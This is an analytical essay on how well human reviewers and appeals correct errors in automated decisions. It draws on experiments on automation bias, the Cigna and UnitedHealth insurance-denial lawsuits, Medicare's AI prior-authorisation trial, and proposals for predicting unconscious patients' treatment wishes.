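Even a good appeal process leaves most mistakes uncorrected if few people use it. Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 5% of them appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. Fifty people appeal and 40 get the decision corrected, so 960 wrong refusals stand. Perfect review would raise the number of corrections from 40 to 50, whereas doubling the share of people who appeal would raise it to 80. Clear notices and an easy appeal form could therefore lead to more corrections than better reviewers would.

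The 50 who appeal probably have more time and confidence than the rest, and they may be better at reading official letters. The Blueprint warned that people who have trouble with an automated system may be the most likely to need human help, and recommended that organisations test whether they can get it.

Review before the decision does not depend on anyone complaining. A reviewer who checked every refusal beforehand would need to catch only slightly more than 4% of the 1,000 wrong ones to correct more than 40. If she caught 30%, she would correct 300 and miss 700.

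She would also have to read all the correct refusals. Suppose the 1,000 wrong refusals are among 100,000 refusals in total. At three minutes each, checking them all takes 5,000 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each of the 300 corrections. Now suppose the organisation reviews only on request, and 950 people it rightly refused appeal along with the 50 it wrongly refused. At half an hour each, the 1,000 appeals take 500 hours, or 12.5 hours for each of the 40 corrections. Review on request takes a tenth of the total time and somewhat less time per correction, but it leaves 260 more people wrongly refused. Because only 4% of the appeals succeed, a manager might well conclude that the software is nearly always right about the people who appeal and that there is no need to worry about the others.

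Review on request is a much better option when people notice a mistake at once and can easily reverse it. If a bank's software blocks a genuine card payment, the customer finds out at the till, knows the payment was hers and can confirm it by phone. If 90% of such customers respond and the bank releases 95% of their payments, it corrects 855 of every 1,000 wrong blocks. Having an employee check every suspicious payment first would delay far more customers, and for longer. The person who appeals also brings information that a reviewer checking the file in advance may not have.

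These advantages largely disappear when the harm is hard to reverse. A patient may win an appeal against an insurer too late to get the treatment, and a student may win one against an exam grade after losing a university place. In such cases, as with an eviction, the review has to come before the decision, unless the organisation suspends the decision until the appeal is over.

Organisations could also make more use of the appeals they receive. The Blueprint called for a successful challenge to lead to safeguards against the same error in future decisions, and to a reversal of the old decision's consequences for the person concerned. An organisation can also search its past decisions for the same error, although Article 22(3), Article 22C and Article 86 do not require this. If half of the 960 uncorrected refusals came from software that counted training as unemployment, an employer that searched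 its records after the electrician's appeal could reopen 480 cases without waiting for further complaints.

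## How well reviewers catch a system's mistakes

A reviewer can correct a system's errors, but she can also overturn correct outputs. If the system's error rate is e, and she corrects a share d of its errors and overturns a share f of its correct outputs, the final error rate is e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f, the errors she missed plus the errors she added. Her review reduces errors only if she corrects more than she adds, which means e × d must be greater than (1 − e) × f.

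Suppose she checks 10,000 decisions, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the correct outputs.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review | Share of her overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 | 77% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 | 41% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 | 12% |

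The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. When the system is more accurate, she has fewer errors to find and more correct outputs that she might wrongly change. Below an error rate of about 7%, she adds more errors than she removes. The last column gives a simpler test, because review reduces the number of errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right.

An employer that buys better software therefore needs a reviewer who wrongly overturns a smaller share of correct outputs. At an error rate of 5%, if she overturned 2% of them instead of 3%, she would correct 200 errors and add 190, a net gain of 10 that would barely justify her salary. Better software may also lower d, since its remaining errors are probably less obvious.

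So far, wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals have counted as equally bad. Suppose that the 10,000 outputs are all refusals, 500 of them wrong, and that a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm as a wrongful approval. The reviewer prevents 200 wrongful refusals, or 400 units of harm, and causes 285 wrongful approvals, or 285 units. Her review reduces total harm even though it increases the number of errors. If she checks 10,000 approvals at the same rates, she prevents 200 units of harm and causes 570. An organisation that worries most about wrongful refusals should therefore spend its reviewers' time on refusals. The European Commission also wanted banks to do this, according to its 1992 commentary. The bank and the applicant may not agree on the ratio, though, because the bank loses money on bad loans while the applicant bears the harm of a refusal.

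### Human and machine against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

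Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This shortfall was 0.27 when the task was to choose between fixed options, which is the closest to reviewing a decision. The result depended heavily on who was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people.

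In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in pictures. People got 55% of the hotel reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI. Because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the whole difference between 69% and 90% came from people's overrides. On hotel reviews, people added four more errors per 100 than they removed. On birds, they removed 17 more than they added, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

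The results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular office. The experiments also used systems that are more than three years old. If newer systems outperform people on more tasks, the loss of 0.54 may be the more relevant figure, at least for the kinds of cases the system has judged accurately.

People who are often wrong alone can gain even from a mediocre system. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested American caseworkers who help clients with benefit programmes such as food stamps. Caseworkers working alone answered accurately 49% of the time. Others saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53% to 100%. A caseworker who copied the chatbot every time would have beaten 49% even at the lowest accuracy level, so someone can show severe automation bias and still give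 better advice than they would alone. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report that newer staff gained most. They were writing for Nava, which developed the chatbot and so had an interest in the result. Newer staff are presumably also the least able to tell when a suggestion is wrong.

### Missed errors and needless corrections

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured missed errors and wrongful corrections separately, which makes their experiment unusually easy to compare with the formula. They recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. They scored the last seven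 tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly, but their accuracy varied widely with the kind of error. They caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were on every screen. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. A reviewer who catches most typing errors can therefore still miss most errors that take knowledge of the subject to spot. The electrician whose training the hiring software counted as unemployment would need a reviewer who is good at catching the second kind.

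Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This led them to reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. However, more than half of the scored figures in this experiment were wrong. If the system were wrong only 5% of the time, the same shift would reduce the total number of errors, because far more of the outputs would be correct. An employer could cite that lower total to defend making overrides laborious, but the harm would fall on people whose wrongful rejection by the system went uncorrected.

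Participants who had expressed distrust of AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than those who liked it. Hiring sceptics as reviewers may have a drawback, however. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, trust in chatbots made participants more accurate when the chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A sceptic is likely to catch more of a system's mistakes (a higher d) but also to reject more of its correct answers (a higher f).

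Suppose a trusting reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 3% of correct outputs, the rates used above, while a sceptic catches 60% and wrongly overturns 10%. Each reviews 7,000 outputs, of which 4,000 are wrong, the same proportion as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Counting the correct outputs they overturn, the trusting reviewer leaves 2,490 errors and the sceptic 1,900. If only 5% of the outputs are wrong, the trusting reviewer leaves about 410 errors and the sceptic 805, compared with 350 without any review. Results from a laboratory in which half of the advice is bad may therefore not carry over to offices where errors are rare.

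### Advice that fits what the reviewer already thinks

Reviewers may follow a system's advice more readily when it agrees with their own opinions or prejudices, which researchers call selective adherence. Reviewers who do this may let discrimination through. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals would prevent it. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who did well.

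About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and Germans. Their screens showed how each characteristic had affected the grade, and the researchers told them that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, but followed neither closely. Even when two applicants' grades differed by two points, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always doing so. This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The fair model did not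 remove discrimination by nationality. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI, so the software seems to have added its bias to theirs.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, looked for selective adherence more directly. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in a second experiment, they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

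In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found something similar among Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to act against crime. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This is reassuring if an officer's intuition is sound, because she will reject bad advice, but it also means that reviewers are least likely to catch the errors they would have made themselves. If an employer trains its software on its recruiters' past decisions and then has the same recruiters check the results, many of the software's errors will probably be of this kind.

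*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rate of agreement, from a hiring experiment with simulated advice from a language model in which 528 people screened résumés. Each list had two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and an unqualified fifth candidate included to disguise the study's purpose, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With no AI or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the advice was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured roughly 90% of the time, as HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports.

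It is not obvious why people followed the advice so much more closely here than in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. One explanation is that the four qualified candidates were so closely matched that participants had little reason to prefer one, so they followed the advice. The type of task is less likely to explain the difference, because both experiments involved hiring. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that earlier research found over-reliance mainly in diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover, and reluctance to use algorithms mainly in forecasts about people, which fits the Joint Research Centre's result. If the close match between candidates does explain the difference, a biased system influences reviewers most in close cases, where no single choice looks like a mistake. Someone would have to compare many decisions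 to notice the pattern.

### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than one might expect from these experiments. They decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that condenses a family's public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

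For some time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. No ethics board would have allowed researchers to introduce such a fault deliberately. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the software was introduced.

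Workers dropped 34% of all the cases marked as mandatory, but 43% of those marked by mistake. They did better still when the score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and in about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% of those in the second. This suggests that the workers had recognised families with real problems. They had probably never noticed that the software was faulty, but they did not need to, because they could judge a family from other information.

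The figures 43% and 34% cannot be used directly as d and f. That would make the workers look like poor reviewers, who would reduce errors only if about 40% of the marks were wrong. But a "wrong" score in this study is one that the software miscalculated, and an investigation can be the wrong decision even when the score is calculated correctly. For example, the agency might have visited the same family the week before. The study is good evidence that experienced workers do not follow a score blindly and that their departures from it track real risk, but it does not measure whether they reduced the total number of bad decisions.

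These workers had several things that laboratory subjects usually lack. They knew what the caller had said, which the score did not include. They had time to open the county's records, where the information that the software had misread was still correct. They had also made the same decisions for years without a score. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw exactly the facts that the generic model used. They could weigh those facts differently, but they had no other information about an applicant.

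De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could not test which of these advantages mattered. They ask whether workers who joined after the software arrived, and so never learned to decide without it, would do as well. This seems the most worrying question about the result, because if the workers' experience made the difference, the agency loses some of its protection each time one of the experienced workers retires.

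*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a later trial of such a score at a child protection agency, where teams of about five people decide each morning which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20, which they were free to ignore. They looked at it in at least 73% of those decisions. In a sample of 4,681, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, even though the agency investigated the same share of families as before.

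The teams got this result without investigating more of the families with high scores. Their notes suggest that the software saved them the work of searching through a family's history, and that they paid more attention to what the software left out, such as a recent change in the household. The trial is strong evidence that software can help people decide. The evidence that people also improved on the software is weaker, because legal and practical obstacles prevented the trial from including a group of families for whom the software decided alone. Grimon and Mills had to estimate what it would have done, and in their estimates the teams with the score did better than the software alone.

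### Explanations and training

Having the system explain its output is the most common proposal for helping reviewers see where it went wrong, but on average it has not worked. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, and explanations had no effect on the Dutch officers' trust. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment by its authors in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with several rounds of practice and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

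Averages may hide the cases in which explanations do help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws, reviews earlier research on people. In some of those studies, explanations increased over-reliance, but they reduced it where checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. If the explanation is "Low score because of three years without an employer", the recruiter can check it against the electrician's CV in half a minute. A list of the weights that a model gives to age, income and education shows her how it reached its grade, but gives her nothing to compare the grade with. It may also make the grade look more carefully considered than it was. In Allegheny County, the software gave a score without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing workers the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might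 have persuaded them that they need not open the records.

There is less direct evidence that training helps reviewers catch mistakes than its place in the law would suggest. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues all received three screens of instruction and two worked examples, but they missed 69% of the errors that required them to apply the rules. They were online workers with a few minutes of instruction, so we can infer little about a month-long course for loan officers. But the result suggests that a short online module, which is what many employers will probably buy, would not achieve much.

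The content of the training ought to matter more than its length. A general warning that AI makes mistakes encourages scepticism, which is likely to raise both d and f. One possible remedy for automation bias listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is to help users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. For the hiring software, that would mean telling recruiters that it handles gaps in employment badly but is reliable about professional licences. A recruiter who knows this can override more of the wrong scores without also overriding more of the right ones. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for similar guidance on when to override, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been good. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers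 data on their own performance, which is sensible, though an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

### Showing uncertainty

A system can also display a confidence level for each output, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from this either. An organisation can instead use the confidence levels to decide which cases a person should review.

If the system marks 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions as uncertain, these might contain 300 of the 500 errors. A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct decisions would then fix 120 errors and add 21 by checking only the uncertain cases. That leaves 401 errors, compared with 585 when she checked all 10,000 decisions. The result improves, even though she reviews no more accurately, because the system is wrong often enough in the uncertain cases for her to fix more errors than she adds.

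Vaccaro and colleagues favour dividing the work so that the AI does only the parts at which it is clearly better. Only three of the experiments they collected had fixed such a division in advance. In those three, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The method leaves 200 errors among the other 9,000 people, and nobody will look for them because the system was confident. The electrician could easily be one of the 200, since treating training as unemployment would not lower the system's confidence. Under the British regulator's draft criteria, those 9,000 decisions would also count as solely automated and need the legal safeguards.

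### Asking for the reviewer's judgment first

The remaining proposal is that the reviewer record her own decision before seeing the system's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes a person think about the case when she might otherwise just agree. Earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. But people can still abandon a good first judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts did so in favor of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments.

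Having reviewers decide before they see the system's answer is most useful for finding cases that need another look. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of 10,000 decisions to approve or refuse, the reviewer alone is wrong in 15%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 1,850 cases. The system is wrong in 425 of these and the reviewer in the other 1,425, so always using her answer would add far more errors than it corrected. Always using the system's answer would leave all 500 of its errors in place. The organisation could instead have a second reviewer of the same ability decide the 1,850 cases without seeing either answer. About 278 of these decisions would be wrong. Adding the 75 cases in which the system and the first reviewer made the same mistake gives about 353 errors, compared with 500 for the system alone.

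Two people who are each three times as likely as the software to be wrong can therefore reduce its errors by almost a third. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a misleading file tends to mislead everyone who reads it. The software also saves the organisation no reading time, because the first reviewer has to decide all 10,000 cases from scratch and the second has to decide another 1,850.

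## Health: treatment, insurance cover and patients' own wishes

In health care, the reviewer is usually a doctor, who should know more about the subject than most participants in those experiments. A doctor may have to sign off on three different kinds of decision: whether an insurer pays for a test, how to diagnose and treat a patient, and what an unconscious patient would have wanted.

### A refusal to pay for a blood test

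In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test confirmed it. The insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The refusal letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found out how Cigna produced such letters. The company kept a list, called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), of the illnesses for which it accepted each test or treatment. If a claim did not match the list, software marked it for refusal and sent it in a batch to a medical director. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three minutes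 per claim would have taken them 15,000 hours instead of about 100.

The system was meant to make refusing claims cheap. Former executives said that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process when a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, so Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year, saving $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than a proper review would have cost, so the plan made financial sense only if doctors did not review the claims individually.

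Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews come after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. But a patient who has to pay for one test may decide not to have another.

Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Van Terheyden did, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test. In this case, reviewing the patient's records changed the outcome only when the reviewer was independent of the insurer.

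Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

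The judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about the software because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases and they had no evidence to the contrary. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The proposed schedule would give the plaintiffs until 29 October to file their arguments for representing everyone affected.

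### Nineteen days of rehabilitation

PxDx was a list of rules, but nH Predict, the software in the case against UnitedHealth, predicts how many days of care each patient will need after leaving hospital. It does this by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the insurance that the US government provides mainly to people over 65. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict only helps staff to tell families and care providers what a patient may need. A spokesperson quoted in Becker’s *Judge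 denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

Nobody can calculate nH Predict's error rate from the figures in the complaint, although they are the source of the often-repeated claim that it is 90%. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, this would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients probably appeal the worst refusals most often, which would put the rate below 90%.

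Potter reports that in 2023 staff at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the software projected or risk discipline. For a patient projected to stay 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Even if naviHealth averaged the results over many patients, an employee who gave one patient an extra week would have had to take days away from others to meet the target. If the report is right, humans could have made every decision and still had very little freedom to depart from the prediction.

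As in the Cigna case, the patients' remaining claims allege a broken promise. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Federal law overrode several claims under state law, but these contract claims survived. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), made UnitedHealth hand over documents on whether it had designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI board had found. The court did not make it produce the source code, which seems sensible because the code would not show whether staff could disagree with the prediction, the issue in dispute.

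The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The increase is consistent with the patients' account, but also with UnitedHealth having previously paid for too much care. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

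### What the refusing clinician has to do

When Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches, California already allowed only a licensed clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Under *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician competent in the medical question must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

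The software must not rely solely on data about groups of patients, which would matter for any tool like nH Predict. When an insurer refuses a request, it must also give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. A clinician who signs 60,000 refusals a month would struggle to take the resulting calls. The statute requires a decision within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but sets no minimum time for reading the file.

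Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes, and to have a health professional with suitable expertise review any refusal based on medical necessity. Medicare's administrators have also told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment for care. The refusal in Lokken's case came before these rules.

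Several states have followed California with different wording. Nebraska forbids insurers to make an algorithm the sole basis of a refusal, so an insurer could argue that a quick signature is a second basis. Texas forbids an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", but an insurer could still say that its software only proposes refusals and a doctor makes them. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, puts the duty on the doctor, who must review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This wording is the hardest to reconcile with signing refusals in batches, though an inspector would still need to know how long the doctor had each file open.

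### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorisation, meaning approval before a doctor treats a patient. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers Medicare, began a six-year trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, known as WISeR, covers services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections into the spine. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), doctors can either ask a private technology company for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

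Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every refusal, but the companies' pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim. To balance this, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and its pay formula includes a quality multiplier.

The threat of an appeal deters wrongful refusals less than it might seem to. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the service and submitted a claim. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests, and in ten of those cases the doctor treats the patient anyway and appeals. If eight appeals succeed, the company loses its payment for those eight cases. Doctors can also resubmit a request or discuss it with a reviewer, which would correct some of the other 92 refusals, but the company loses no payment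 when a patient gives up after the first refusal.

In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October, Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with others over the first six months. Use of the steroid injections fell by about 15% and of the other targeted services by about 20%, while other services showed no significant change, according to Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. This is good evidence that the trial reduced the use of these services, but not that the procedures patients didn't have were unnecessary, even if most patients gain little from them. Some of the fall may also come from doctors who stopped requesting approval, which would leave no request for a clinician to review.

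Delays can harm patients even when there is no refusal for a human to review. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the letters by suing the agency. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of patient harm in an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages. The agency's letters are the stronger evidence, because the group has campaigned on the issue, while CMS had good reason to want its trial to look orderly. WISeR's rule on human review would not have helped a patient stuck in a backlog, but California's law at least forbids software to delay care.

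### A treating doctor with wrong advice

Unlike an insurer's doctor, who never meets the patient, a treating doctor can examine and question her, and so learn things that the system's output doesn't include. Such information helped the child welfare workers in Allegheny County, but experiments find that wrong advice can still badly mislead doctors.

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Every radiologist could see the full image and was free to disagree, so neither missing information nor a lack of authority explains the result.

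Language models can have a similar effect. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, their scores on those cases averaged about 23 points lower. The training evidently did not prevent this, though the trial cannot show whether doctors without it would have done worse.

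As in other laboratory studies, wrong advice was far more common here than it would be from a good system. Doctors can also reject advice that is right. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Access to GPT-4 made little difference to their scores, which were 76% with it and 74% without, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2025 trial on treatment decisions, GPT-4 did raise doctors' scores, to about the level of the model alone.

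Hospitals may still need doctors to find out the facts of a case, even where a doctor's veto over the software's diagnosis makes the result worse. In a written case, a doctor has already asked the right questions and selected the facts that matter. Bean and colleagues tested what happens without that help in a randomised trial of about 1,300 members of the public, published in 2026. Given the full description of a case, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models about the same cases named one less than 35% of the time, partly because they left out important details. Current models are much stronger than the ones in these trials, but that does not make patients better at describing their symptoms.

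### Protecting the override, and removing the signature

The *Right to Override Act*, which Senator Markey introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would require health care employers to let clinicians override an AI system whenever they think it appropriate for the patient. Employers could not dismiss, discipline or demote them for it, or give them a worse schedule. A clinician punished for an override could sue for damages, including a fixed sum of $5,000 to $20,000 per violation. The bill also covers licensed professionals who decide on coverage for insurers, so a target like naviHealth's would be hard to enforce against them.

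The bill would do less to help a doctor who fails to notice that the advice is wrong. Nobody would have punished the radiologists for disagreeing. The bill requires training on a system's limitations, but the trial in Pakistan gives little reason to rely on training alone. The bill also forbids employers to share data on how often an individual clinician overrides the system. This stops managers from ranking doctors by how often they follow its advice, but it may make it harder to help a doctor who keeps overriding correct advice. Employers could still study the system's performance.

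Utah, by contrast, has stopped requiring a doctor's approval for some prescription renewals. Under a pilot that the state announced in January 2026, software from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. It checks the patient's prescription history, asks about symptoms and side effects, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The pilot excludes some riskier drugs, such as those with a high potential for abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

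There is a good case for starting with renewals, because a doctor and a patient have already chosen the drug, and a patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of it. But renewals also give doctors a chance to notice that a drug no longer suits the patient. A review of 250 cases would detect a common problem but could easily miss a rare one. If 1% of renewals were dangerous, the chance of finding none among 250 would be about 8%. Even if the review found none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 dangerous renewals in 100,000. Doctors would need to keep checking a random sample long after the first 250 to rule that out.

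### What an unconscious patient would want

When a woman is unconscious after a stroke, her doctors may have to decide whether to keep her on a ventilator. If she left no instructions, they usually ask a close relative what she would have chosen. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined illnesses and their relatives tried to guess the answers. The relatives were right about 68% of the time.

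The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in different conditions, then fit a model that relates their answers to characteristics such as age, sex and religion. The model would estimate the probability that a particular unconscious patient would want a given treatment. In 2024 Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on what the patient had written or said.

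The main argument for a predictor is that the decision should follow the patient's values, and that using a more accurate estimate of them respects her more. Relatives may confuse her wishes with their own, or be unable to face letting her die. Many also suffer for a long time after having to decide, and a prediction could ease that burden. For patients with no relatives, the alternative is often a doctor's guess.

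Sharadin argued in 2018 that a statistic about similar people, even an accurate one, is not the right kind of reason for a decision about this patient. The personal version partly answers this objection because it draws on the patient's own words. Accuracy on average can also hide who gets the wrong treatment. Suppose that 75 of 100 similar patients would want the ventilator and 25 would refuse it. A predictor that uses only these figures would recommend the ventilator for everyone and be wrong about all 25 who would refuse. Relatives who are right 68% of the time in both groups would make more mistakes overall, but they would be right about 17 of those 25. For a patient with unusual wishes, a relative who knows her could therefore be much better protection than the predictor.

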